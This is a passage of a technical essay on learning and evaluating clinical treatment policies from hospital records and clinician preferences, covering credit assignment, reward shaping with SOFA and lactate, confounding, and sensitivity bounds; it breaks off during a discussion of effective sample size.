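A hospital may have good records and know how its clinicians would score any completed course of care, but to improve treatment it still has to work out which decisions made a course go well or badly. This credit-assignment problem gets harder as courses get longer because, as *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, many different combinations of decisions could have led to the same result.

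### Dividing one score among four visits

Suppose doctors choose a high or low dose of an anticoagulant at each of four visits. A high first dose always makes the blood test at the second visit too high, and clinicians score such courses of treatment 2 instead of 4. Later doses do not affect the score. A reward model has to divide each score among the four visits, and there is more than one way to do this.

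| Reward model | First dose | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X | High | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | Low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | High | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Model X penalises the high dose. Model Y penalises arriving at the second visit with a high blood test, whatever the doctor does next. For any given trajectory, the two models give the same total, so judgments about whole trajectories cannot distinguish them, no matter how many are collected.

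This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy. Q-learning adds the later rewards to each decision's own reward, so a high first dose lowers the total reward by two points under either model. But if the hospital used the step rewards to assess individual doctors, the second doctor would lose points under model Y for the first doctor's dose.

Having too little data is a bigger problem. Four visits with two possible doses allow only 16 sequences, but the 25 treatments and 18 steps in the sepsis study by Tan and colleagues allow about 10²⁵, far more than its 25,370 hospital stays. An algorithm therefore has to assume something about how decisions combine to produce a score. It usually assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the patient's state and treatment at that step.

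### How much data one score per trajectory requires

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie calculate how much data this assumption makes sufficient. A course has H decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and each recorded trajectory has one noisy label that equals the true total on average. The goal is a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best policy's. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories that suffices is proportional to

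C · H⁴ / ε².

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often a combination of state and treatment occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the records. If the best policy always gives a treatment that doctors gave to half of the same patients, C is about 2, rising to about 100 if doctors gave it to only one in a hundred.

Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound that grows as H⁴/ε², so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. When the records contain a separate reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound grows as H³/ε². They attribute the extra factor of H to having one label instead of one for each of the H steps.

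A simple example explains the fourth power of H. At each step, one of two treatments is better by a small amount Δ, and doctors choose between them at random. The label is either 0 or H, with probabilities set so that its average equals the trajectory's total reward. Choosing the better treatment at one step raises the chance of a label of H by Δ/H, so detecting the difference takes roughly (H/Δ)² trajectories. A policy that chooses wrongly at a fixed share of steps loses about HΔ. To keep this loss below ε, the algorithm must detect differences as small as ε/H, which takes roughly H⁴/ε² trajectories. The fourth power appears even though the example has no uncertainty about how patients will respond and doctors use both treatments equally often.

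The required data grows as H⁴ when totals range from 0 to H, so that longer courses can have larger totals. If a hospital instead scores every course from 0 to 1, whatever its length, and measures ε on that scale, the required data grows only as H². Going from 4 decisions to 18 multiplies the required data by about 410 on the first scale and about 20 on the second.

Rare severe outcomes require a small ε. If death scores 0 and the best recovery scores 1, a one-percentage-point difference in death rates changes a policy's value by at most 0.01, so 1/ε² has to be at least 10,000. This overstates the problem because it assumes the worst case, in which good and bad labels are about equally common. When only 1% of patients die, the variance of the labels is about one twenty-fifth as large, and the required number of trajectories should fall roughly in proportion.

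### Fitting rewards, values and a policy together

Ren and Xie's algorithm learns the step rewards and the policy together. In each round, it takes the current policy and looks for step rewards and predicted future totals that minimise a weighted sum of three losses.

The first loss is the predicted advantage of the policy's treatments over the ones doctors gave. Minimising it favours low estimates of how much the policy would improve care, which is a form of pessimism. The second loss measures how far the total predicted at one decision is from that step's reward plus the total predicted at the next decision. Some of this error is unavoidable because patients respond unpredictably, so the algorithm subtracts an estimate of that part. The third loss is the squared difference between each trajectory's label and the sum of its step rewards.

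The algorithm then shifts the policy towards treatments with higher predicted totals and starts the next round. After the last round, it picks one round at random for each new patient and follows that round's policy for the whole course of treatment.

The third loss constrains only the totals, so it can't distinguish model X from model Y. But the growth of errors in the totals is limited when the policy changes. If the fitted totals have a root-mean-square error of e on the recorded trajectories, their average error under a new policy is at most √(HC) · e, where C now measures how well the records cover that policy. With H = 18 decisions and C = 2, an error of 0.1 can grow to at most 0.6. The records therefore need to cover the new policy's individual decisions but not its complete sequences, which may be very rare. If doctors choose between two treatments at random, any particular sequence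 of 18 occurs on average once in 262,144 courses.

These guarantees fail if the score isn't the kind of sum the algorithm assumes. For example, if the risk of a bleed depends on the total dose over a week but the state includes only the latest blood pressure, no set of step rewards will fit the score.

### Why large score gaps make comparisons less informative

When clinicians compare trajectories instead of scoring them, Ren and Xie replace the third loss with the Bradley–Terry loss. The leading part of their bound depends on H, C and ε as before, but is multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. They treat these constants as fixed, but the constants grow very quickly with the largest possible difference in score.

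If clinicians' consistency is 1, the number of comparisons that the leading part of the bound requires is multiplied by

1 + 2 / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that a clinician prefers the worst possible trajectory to the best one. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so these two trajectories can differ by H points.

| Number of decisions | How often a clinician prefers the worst trajectory | Factor by which the requirement grows |
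|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 114 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 18 | 1 in 66 million | 130 million |

The factor is large because clinicians nearly always choose the better of two very different trajectories, which is also why comparisons provide so little information about the severity of death. If the scale has to include the break-even gap of 50 points between day 5 and death, the factor is about 10²².

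The bound gives a sufficient number of comparisons, but fewer may be enough. It uses the largest possible gap even if most pairs are close, and close pairs are much more informative. But fatal bleeds are the outcomes most likely to produce large gaps. Limiting the largest gap to 4 points for courses of any length makes the factor grow with H² instead of exponentially, but it still reaches about 2,300 at 18 decisions.

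### When every step has to succeed

Not every goal is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie consider trajectories that succeed only if every step does, with one label for overall success or failure. They prove that learning a good policy can then require a number of trajectories proportional to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of decisions. With 2ᴴ⁻² trajectories or fewer (65,536 for 18 decisions, 268 million for 30), any algorithm will in some cases produce a policy whose chance of success is, on average, at least 12.5 percentage points below the best policy's.

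In the example behind the proof, each step has one right and one wrong treatment, and a single wrong treatment ruins the whole course. Doctors choose at random, so one course in 16 succeeds when there are four decisions, and one in 262,144 when there are 18. Almost all labels mark the course as a failure without showing which steps were wrong or how many.

When severe events are rare, as under regime A, the goal of avoiding them at every stage is almost a sum over steps, so the H⁴ result is a better guide than the exponential one. If a step succeeds whenever the patient has no severe event, the value of a policy is the probability of getting through the whole course without one. This resembles the goal in the example, except that nearly every course there fails. With four steps that each carry a 0.25% risk, the chance of avoiding all events is 99.004%, and subtracting the four risks from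 100% gives 99.000%. The approximation breaks down when risks are high. With 18 steps that each carry a 10% risk, only 15% of patients avoid every event, but subtracting the risks from 100% gives −80%.

Ren and Xie also prove that, for some goals that aren't sums, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with H if two coefficients stay moderate. The first measures how much information about the step rewards is missing from a single label. In the example, it is at least H · 2ᴴ⁻¹, or 2.4 million for 18 decisions. The second measures how much information is lost when the algorithm works backwards. A step's success matters only if the rest of the course also succeeds. If the chance of that is always at least v, the second coefficient is at most 1/v², which is 1.02 for v = 0.99. The second coefficient is therefore small when failures are rare, but the first can still be large.

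### What the date of an event adds

The exponential bound assumes that nobody recorded the result of each step, but hospital records often show when a bleed happened. In the example, if care continued after every failure and the record showed the result of each step, a single course of care would reveal the right treatment at all H steps.

Recording the date of a death is less useful, because death ends the course before the later steps. To learn the right treatment for the last step of the example, researchers would need a course in which doctors had made every earlier choice correctly. Only one course in 8 meets this condition with four decisions, and one in 131,072 with 18, so dates alone don't remove the exponential requirement. They help much more under regime A, where at least 99% of patients reach every decision.

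Ren and Xie give another example of the information lost when feedback is a single total. Their rule stops counting rewards after the first one that is zero or negative. Two steps worth 1 each, followed by a disaster worth −1, are then labeled with the same total, 1, as ten steps worth 0.1 each. A record of the separate steps would distinguish the two cases.

However, an event can occur days after its cause. For example, a dose on day 1 can cause a bleed on day 4. The date of the bleed rules out doses given after it, but an algorithm can trace the bleed to the first dose only if the record includes something that links them, such as a blood test on day 2. A clinician's preference between two finished courses of treatment includes neither the date nor the link, so the hospital should give the algorithm the dated events as well as the comparisons.

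### Rewards from organ-failure scores and lactate

The usual remedy for sparse feedback is to reward signs of improvement during care. Sepsis researchers often use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up scores for six organ systems, and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a widely used design that adds +15 for survival or −15 for death to a reward at each step:

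r = −c₀ · [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − c₁ · (change in SOFA) − c₂ · tanh(change in lactate).

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses this design and explains that tanh caps the lactate term so that step rewards don't dominate the final outcome.

Such rewards give the algorithm feedback after every decision. Riachi and colleagues note that a reward for survival alone requires more data, makes credit assignment harder and gives noisier estimates of a policy's value. But Ren and Xie's comparison assumes step rewards that add up to the true goal. SOFA scores recorded at each step don't meet that assumption because they are only a proxy for the goal.

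Step rewards can easily outweigh a rare death. Survival and death differ by 30 points, so a one-percentage-point difference in death rates is worth 0.3 points. If patients under regime A average just over 0.3 more points from their SOFA and lactate results than patients under regime B, regime A ranks higher even though one more patient in a hundred dies. The 2026 paper also subtracts 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines. Ignoring the step rewards, violating the guidelines when every patient survives scores the same as following them when a third of patients die.

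The cap on lactate can also produce a net reward when lactate rises quickly and then returns slowly to its starting level. Suppose c₂ is 1 and a patient's lactate rises by 3 in one step, then falls by 1 in each of the next three. The rise subtracts 0.995 points and the three falls add 2.285, so the patient gains 1.29 points, while a patient with stable lactate gains nothing. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score has a similar flaw, since a score that alternates between 3 and 4 avoids the penalty that a steady 3 incurs at every step.

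SOFA itself has two weaknesses as a reward:

- Its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A policy can therefore improve the score by giving less of the drug, even if the patient's blood pressure is no better.
- It changes in coarse jumps. *TECM* (2025) gives the example of platelet counts of 102 and 149, which both score 1, while 99 scores 2. The paper replaces the jumps with a smooth curve.

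A policy trained with the SOFA and lactate design recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its developers attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation, that doctors nearly always treated these patients aggressively. The training data therefore showed aggressive treatment followed by heavily penalised SOFA scores, but included almost no similar patients who went without it. This lack of comparison cases is a failure of positivity, and rewarding intermediate results made it look like evidence against aggressive treatment.

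Tan and colleagues compared this kind of reward with one based only on survival, using the same learning algorithm. The rank correlations with death were almost identical, at −0.63 with SOFA and lactate and −0.64 without them. Both are near the strongest possible for these patients, which suggests that the final reward largely determined the ranking. The correlation with organ-support-free days was lower with SOFA and lactate (0.30 against 0.38). Departing from the recommended treatment had about the same association with death for both policies. These associations give little reason to think that adding the SOFA and lactate rewards helped.

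Another option is to keep an intermediate measure out of the reward. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate, so a policy earns no reward for lowering lactate below that limit. Its reward still uses a smoothed SOFA score.

### Intermediate rewards that preserve the best policy

Researchers can add step rewards without changing which policy is best by using potential-based shaping. They choose a function Φ that gives each patient state a number, then add

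γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ = 1 and Φ set to zero at the end of care, these additions cancel except for the starting value.

For example, suppose Φ is minus the SOFA score and a patient's scores at four decisions are 8, 10, 6 and 3. The additions are −2, +4, +3 and, at the end, +3, which total 8. For a patient whose scores are 8, 12, 14 and 15 before death, the additions are −4, −2, −1 and +15, which also total 8. The additions give feedback during both patients' care, but they can't change how the two courses rank. Models X and Y also differ by additions of this kind, with a Φ of 2 for a high blood test at the second visit and 0 for everything else.

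The common sepsis reward doesn't have this form. Its SOFA changes add up to the difference between the first and last scores, so organ failure at the end counts as well as survival. Its other two terms don't cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards designed by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can also favour longer trajectories. For example, a bonus for every stable four-hour period in intensive care would reward keeping patients there.

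Riachi and colleagues suggest basing Φ on the patient's predicted risk of death. Other researchers have used changes in that prediction as the reward itself. This is riskier because the prediction, like the sepsis rewards of Tan and colleagues, assumes usual care afterwards. A policy that continues an anticoagulant despite a warning sign of bleeding may then look safe, because the prediction assumes that doctors will stop the drug, as they normally do. If the prediction is used only as Φ, the best policy stays the same, although a poor prediction can slow learning or mislead an algorithm with limited data.

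Keeping the best policy the same also preserves any mistake in the original reward. *medR* (2026) points out that the guarantee is useful only if the final reward, in its case mortality, already defines ideal care. A hospital could use its clinicians' trajectory scores as the final reward and SOFA as Φ, and the algorithm might then need fewer records. But if the scores value death at −1 when the clinicians actually value it at −20, the best policy will still be regime A, whichever Φ the hospital chooses.

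## Unrecorded reasons for treatments and for preferences

Patient records and clinicians' comparisons reflect choices that the hospital learning from them didn't control. Doctors sometimes chose treatments because of signs that nobody wrote down, and raters from different specialties may have judged different kinds of cases by different standards. Both situations involve confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences the result that researchers measure as well as which treatment a patient received or which cases a rater was shown.

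### Signs that doctors saw but did not record

Namkoong and colleagues point out that clinicians use how patients look and what they say, little of which reaches the electronic record. Many emergency patients also have no earlier record at the hospital. Researchers can lose more information when they simplify the data. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes model that tracks only blood sugar and leaves out kidney function, which affects both the doctor's choice of drug and the patient's later health.

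Suppose 900 patients have identical records, but 300 of them look ill and doctors treat those patients more often. The drug lowers the risk of death by a quarter whether or not a patient looks ill.

| Appearance (not recorded) | Treated patients | Deaths | Untreated patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 200 | 30 (15%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Looks well | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
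| All | 400 | 33 (8.3%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

The records contain only the bottom row, in which the drug seems to raise the death rate from 5.6% to 8.3%. The drug actually lowers the death rate, because 6% of the 900 patients would have died if doctors had treated them all, and 8% if they had treated none. More records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

### Raters who judge different cases

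*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same causal reasoning to people's preferences between a chatbot's answers. It treats the question x and the two answers y and y′ as a treatment given to the rater, and the rater's verdict L as the outcome, where L is 1 if the rater prefers y. Each rater has a potential verdict L(x; y, y′) for every pair, but researchers see only the verdicts on pairs the rater judged. In a hospital, x would be the patient's condition on arrival, and y and y′ would be two courses of care.

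Predicting verdicts on other pairs takes three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded verdict is the rater's potential verdict on the pair they saw.
- Unconfoundedness: the pair a rater sees is independent of the rater's potential verdicts.
- Positivity: every pair has some chance of appearing.

Together they imply that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′],

so the average recorded verdict on a pair is the average that all raters would give. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this identifies the difference in reward between two answers to the same question, but not the rewards themselves.

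Because raters can't see every possible text or hospital stay, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a limited set of features determines the reward, and require only that every combination of features can occur. They tested the effect of correlation between two features, using answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on pairs like those in training, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. A hospital would have this problem if severe bleeds almost always came with long stays, because few comparisons would then separate the two.

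Unconfoundedness fails when raters choose what they judge. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask a chatbot about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model may then learn that niche questions call for jargon, even when a layperson asks them.

Specialties could have the same effect in a hospital. Suppose haematologists prefer a course with a small stroke to one with a moderate bleed 80% of the time, and cardiologists do so 30% of the time, whatever the patient's age. If haematologists judge 90% of the pairs with older patients and cardiologists judge 90% of those with younger ones, raters will prefer the stroke course in 75% of the older pairs and 35% of the younger ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons without the raters' specialties would learn that the stroke is worse for younger patients and the bleed is worse for older ones, although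 no rater's preference depends on age.

Recording each rater's specialty helps only if each specialty has judged both kinds of case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a public dataset in which some labellers judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They varied how often a labeller's prompts matched the labeller's aim, using artificial labels for the mismatched cases. All their reward models received the labeller's aim as an input, and one also had an adversarial component that discouraged it from encoding text features that merely revealed that aim. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%.

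| Training prompts that matched the labeller's aim | Simple model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The better design helped as long as some mismatched cases remained in the training data. Without any, it did slightly worse than the simple model.

A hospital can avoid this kind of confounding by assigning pairs to raters at random, which an open chatbot service can't easily do. In the example, raters would then prefer the stroke course in 55% of pairs in both age groups if the two specialties judged equal numbers of pairs. Raters would still disagree because they differ in expertise, attention and values, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Overrides can't be randomly assigned, because doctors override advice about their own patients.

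When doctors rate their own patients, one unrecorded sign can distort both the treatment data and the preference data. A doctor who saw that a patient looked close to death may have given a stronger drug, and may later rate a seven-day stay as excellent. The reward model's training data show only an ordinary patient, a strong drug and a high rating.

### How far a hidden factor could move the death rate

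Without further assumptions, records can't show how large the confounding is. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on it and calculates every result that would be possible within that limit. Namkoong and colleagues use a limit called Γ (gamma). For two patients with the same recorded history h but different unrecorded factors u and u′, they assume that

[π(a | h, u) / π(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [π(a | h, u′) / π(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ,

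where π is the probability that doctors choose a treatment. The odds of getting treatment a rather than a′ can therefore differ between the two patients by at most a factor of Γ. Setting Γ to 1 restores sequential ignorability. In the example with 900 patients, the odds of getting the drug were 2 to 1 for those who looked ill and 1 to 2 for the others, so Γ was 4.

Importance-sampling weights depend on the probability of treatment, so under this limit, hidden factors can change the weight of one chart relative to another by at most Γ. If a share p of the recorded patients died, the worst case gives every death Γ times the weight of every survivor, and the best case does the opposite:

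highest death rate = Γp / (Γp + 1 − p), lowest death rate = p / (p + Γ(1 − p)).

For regime A, p is 1%. Each death rate implies a different break-even ratio between death and two extra days in hospital.

| Largest change in relative weight | Possible death rate under A | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5% to 2% | 50 to 200 |
| 4 | 0.25% to 3.9% | 26 to 400 |
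| 16 | 0.06% to 14% | 7 to 1,600 |

If Γ is 2 at each of four decisions and the effects multiply, they produce a factor of 16. The hospital would then know almost nothing about the break-even point, even if it knew its clinicians' values perfectly.

These ranges apply when few patients received regime A. If half did, their death rate is known to be 1%, and only the rate the other half would have had under A is uncertain. With Γ at 2, the range for all patients narrows to between 0.75% and 1.5%.

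If nobody died under regime B, its estimated death rate stays at zero for any Γ, because reweighting can't add an outcome that never occurred. A small sample may contain no deaths by chance, so a hospital has to allow for chance as well as confounding.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. If unrecorded differences between raters change the relative weight of verdicts by a factor of 2, a Bradley–Terry gap can move by up to 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) in either direction. That hardly matters for a gap of 50 between day 5 and death, but if the estimated gap between day 5 and day 7 is 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2. Since the hospital needs the ratio of the two gaps, an error in the small one can make that ratio badly wrong.

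### Small confounding at every decision

Namkoong and colleagues give an example of how confounding can grow exponentially. Half of all patients will do well and half will do badly, whether or not they are treated. At each decision, doctors treat the patients who will do well with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) and the others with probability 1/(1 + √Γ). When Γ is 2, these probabilities are 59% and 41%.

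Among patients treated at all T decisions, those who will do well are Γ^(T/2) times as common as the others. If Γ = 2, that ratio is 4 after four decisions, so 80% of always-treated patients do well, compared with 20% of never-treated ones. After ten decisions, the figures are 97% and 3%. An evaluation that ignores the hidden factor would make a useless treatment look highly effective, no matter how many patients it included.

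The factor after four decisions is 4 rather than 16 here because doctors treat about half of the patients each time, and it approaches 16 only when each treatment is uncommon. The unrecorded reason also has to push in the same direction at every decision, which a lasting trait such as frailty might do but a passing symptom would not.

### When only one decision is confounded

Bounds that allow for confounding at every decision are often too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases in which hidden factors affect a single, known decision. For instance, when a patient with sepsis arrives, a doctor may use unrecorded impressions to decide whether to give antibiotics, and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements.

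Their simplest bound divides every positive outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and Γ is 2, a recorded survival rate of 99% gives a lower bound of 49.5%. This is far too pessimistic because it halves the weight of the survivors without giving that weight to anyone else. The better method requires the weights to average 1. It finds the number κ (kappa) at which shortfalls below κ, counted Γ times, balance the excesses above it. Here that means

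2 × 0.01 × κ = 0.99 × (1 − κ),

so κ is 98%, which matches the worst-case death rate of 2%. For more complicated records, a regression with a lopsided squared error estimates κ for each patient history.

The group tested the method in a sepsis simulation with up to five steps, scoring death as −1 and discharge as 1. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. Antibiotics really were better, but simulated doctors gave them more often to patients who were going to improve anyway, so standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bounds stopped showing this at 1.75.

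A second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, shows how the method can prevent a mistake. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly, while the other used the device throughout. Clinicians gave the scarce devices to children they expected to benefit. With a true Γ of 2, standard evaluation ranked the first policy higher even in a version of the simulation where it was worse, but the bounds showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage.

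In both simulations, the researchers knew which decision was confounded. Clinicians in an anticoagulation clinic see the patient at every visit, so it would be hard to justify assuming that only the first dose is confounded. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions leads to an optimisation problem that their technique can't solve.

### Confounding-robust fitted-Q iteration

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every decision but assume that the hidden factors are memoryless, meaning that, given the current recorded state, the current hidden factor doesn't depend on the past. Discomfort on the day of a visit might fit this assumption. Frailty persists between visits, so it doesn't fit unless the record contains good substitutes for it, such as repeated assessments of how well the patient functions.

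Fitted-Q iteration is a form of Q-learning. The robust version replaces each predicted average with its worst case:

α · (average outcome) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes), with α = π + (1 − π)/Λ.

Here, π is the proportion of patients in that recorded state who got the treatment. Λ (lambda) limits how far a hidden factor can move a patient's odds of treatment from the average for that state. Γ instead compares two patients directly, so a Λ of 2 allows a Γ of up to 4. The second average is the conditional value at risk, used here to allow for confounding rather than to express caution about bad outcomes. For example, if half the patients got regime A and 1% of them died, a Λ of 2 means averaging over the third of those patients with the worst outcomes, of whom 3% died. The worst-case death rate is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.5%.

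Handling one step at a time can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the 1% death rate comes from a 0.25% risk after each of four decisions, the treatments are uncommon and Λ is 2. Each risk can at most double, so the total is at most about 2%, compared with 14% when the factors compound. But the amount of narrowing depends on how patients die. If a fatal bleed develops through four recorded stages, and about 32% of patients move from each stage to the next, doubling every step raises the death rate from 1% to 16%. Bruns-Smith and Zhou find a similar contrast in a simple mathematical model, where the penalty for robustness grows in proportion to the number of decisions if disturbances to a patient's condition fade, but can grow exponentially if they build up.

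Researchers can partly check the memoryless assumption. If a hidden factor persists, a patient's earlier history should help predict the next state even when the current state and treatment are known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under technical conditions, confounding is memoryless exactly when earlier history doesn't improve this prediction. Their practical test adds one earlier time step to the prediction and measures whether the error falls. The test seems poorly suited to rare outcomes, since a trait that mattered only for a fatal bleed would barely change the average prediction error. Adding earlier steps to the recorded state can account for hidden factors that last a little longer, but it leaves fewer comparable patients for each history.

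In a small simulation where the hidden factor did persist, ordinary fitted-Q iteration learned a policy worth −2.34, while always giving a moderate treatment was worth 0. The robust version with Λ at 3 reached −1.86, or −1.64 with one earlier step added. The robust version reduced the harm from confounding but recovered less than a third of the loss.

The sepsis case study used intensive-care records from the 72 hours after onset, with 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The researchers included the previous two steps of patient history because both improved predictions, and estimated that a third would reduce the prediction error by at most 2.4%. As the assumed level of confounding, Λ, rose from 1, the policy recommended little treatment or fluids alone for fewer patients, and vasopressors for more. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that this agrees with clinical studies on the dangers of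 excess fluids, but say the case study isn't a medical analysis. The results show that recommendations can depend on the assumed confounding, but they don't show that the robust policy would save lives. With more than two treatments, the method's bounds can be wider than the data require.

### Newer bounds

*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) uses no sensitivity parameter. It assumes that each hidden factor affects one treatment and the next recorded state but has no direct effect later. If a patient didn't get a treatment, their outcome under that treatment could then be anything the researchers consider possible. Working backwards through the decisions gives the lowest and highest expected outcomes. These bounds are sharp, meaning that each is the expected outcome under some model compatible with the data and assumptions.

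For rare outcomes, that range is very wide. If half of patients received regime A and 1% of them died, the death rate if everyone received A could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%. Alvarez and Ferrando propose choosing the regime with the best worst case, which tends to favour whatever doctors already do. Suppose 90% of patients received A and 1% of them died, while 10% received regime B and none of them died. The worst-case death rates are then 10.9% for A and 90% for B, so A has the better worst case however much weight death is given. Alvarez and Ferrando also treat the distribution of the data as known, which leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients.

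Hidden factors that persist over time need a method that doesn't assume they are memoryless. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Zhiqiang Tan, 2023) offers one, which sets a separate limit on their influence in each period. It also requires the weights to be consistent with one another, which rules out some impossible worst cases. The bounds apply to fixed treatment sequences, such as always treating, but not to regimes that respond to a patient's test results. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) bounds a treatment's effect on the probability of surviving to a given time, but only for a single treatment decision.

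### Choosing Γ

The data can't determine Γ, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. They also recommend reporting the value at which the conclusion changes. In the example with 900 patients, the ranges overlap once Γ reaches about 1.5, so the drug no longer appears harmful. Doctors then only need to judge whether a patient's appearance could change the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5.

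The same analysis applies to regimes A and B. If clinicians consider death 150 times as bad as two extra days in hospital, B has the higher expected value as long as A's death rate is above 0.67%. B's advantage holds up to a Γ of about 1.5, or about 3 if they consider death 300 times as bad. For a rare death, the tolerable Γ is roughly the clinicians' ratio divided by the break-even ratio, so uncertainty about values and confounding has to be considered together.

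Another approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If smoking status were the strongest recorded influence and changed the odds by a factor of 3, a researcher might argue that no unrecorded variable has a larger effect. In the sepsis case study, 90% of the changes were below a factor of 1.42 and 99% were below 2.48. But the variables had been transformed and no longer had a clear clinical meaning, so no doctor could say whether a hidden factor was likely to be stronger.

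Randomised data can provide a better reference for setting Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) sets Λ by comparing its bounds with those from a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random. A hospital could do something similar with a small trial of a common outcome, although the hidden factors that predict fatal bleeds might differ.

Researchers disagree about whether such a parameter needs a concrete meaning. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes one view that only how far the usual assumption might be wrong matters, and another that the analysis should describe a plausible reason. The second view seems better in a hospital, because clinicians can't judge a number they can't connect to anything they do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that an evaluation is trustworthy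 despite confounding when the resulting range is narrow. That is true only if the chosen limit Γ is realistic, since a small enough Γ makes any range narrow.

### Asking clinicians for their reasons

If doctors had recorded which of the 900 patients looked ill, researchers could have corrected the estimate. They would have counted each treated patient who looked ill 1.5 times and each who looked well 3 times, giving 54 deaths among 900 patients, the correct 6%.

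The reason can be useful even if a future system can't see it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study information that past records contain but a deployed policy can't use, for example because the law forbids it. At each decision, the correct weight is

(new policy's probability, given the permitted history) / (doctors' probability, given the full history).

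Dropping the reason from the denominator as well would bring the confounding back.

Kim and colleagues also test whether a future policy should use the information. They learn one policy with it and one without it on half of the data, then compare the policies' estimated values on the other half. They recommend collecting the information if the gain in value exceeds the cost of collecting it. In the example, the drug helps both groups, so the best policy treats everyone and gains nothing from knowing who looks ill, even though evaluating the drug would require doctors' impressions.

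Recording reasons doesn't help if doctors always act on them in the same way, because positivity then fails. Some clinical judgment is also hard to put into words, and any important reason that doctors leave out still confounds the result.

For preferences, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to briefly explain their choices, but didn't test this. An explanation such as "the bleed was avoidable" could show that a rater was judging the doctor's decision and not how the patient fared. Stated reasons can still be incomplete, as the Dutch supervisors' comments were. Doctors should therefore record their reasons for a treatment when they choose it, before they know how the patient will fare.

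## Conservative evaluation and learning of treatment policies

Even if clinicians recorded every reason for their choices, the records might contain too few relevant patients to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 courses of care with four decisions each, and a new policy agrees with the clinicians half the time at each decision. If agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the others, only 625 courses, or one in 16, match the new policy throughout.

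Suppose the new policy causes a fatal bleed in one patient in 1,000. The chance that none of the 625 patients had one is 0.999⁶²⁵, or about 54%, so the hospital will more likely than not see no fatal bleeds. If it sees none, it can rule out only rates above 0.48% with 95% confidence, because at that rate 625 patients would still include no fatal bleeds 5% of the time. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 matching courses without a fatal bleed, and therefore about 48,000 records. With ten decisions per course instead of four, only about ten of the original 10,000 courses would match.

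### Effective sample size

Matching courses usually don't count equally, because importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatments were unusual. The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula, in which wᵢ is the weight of patient i:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

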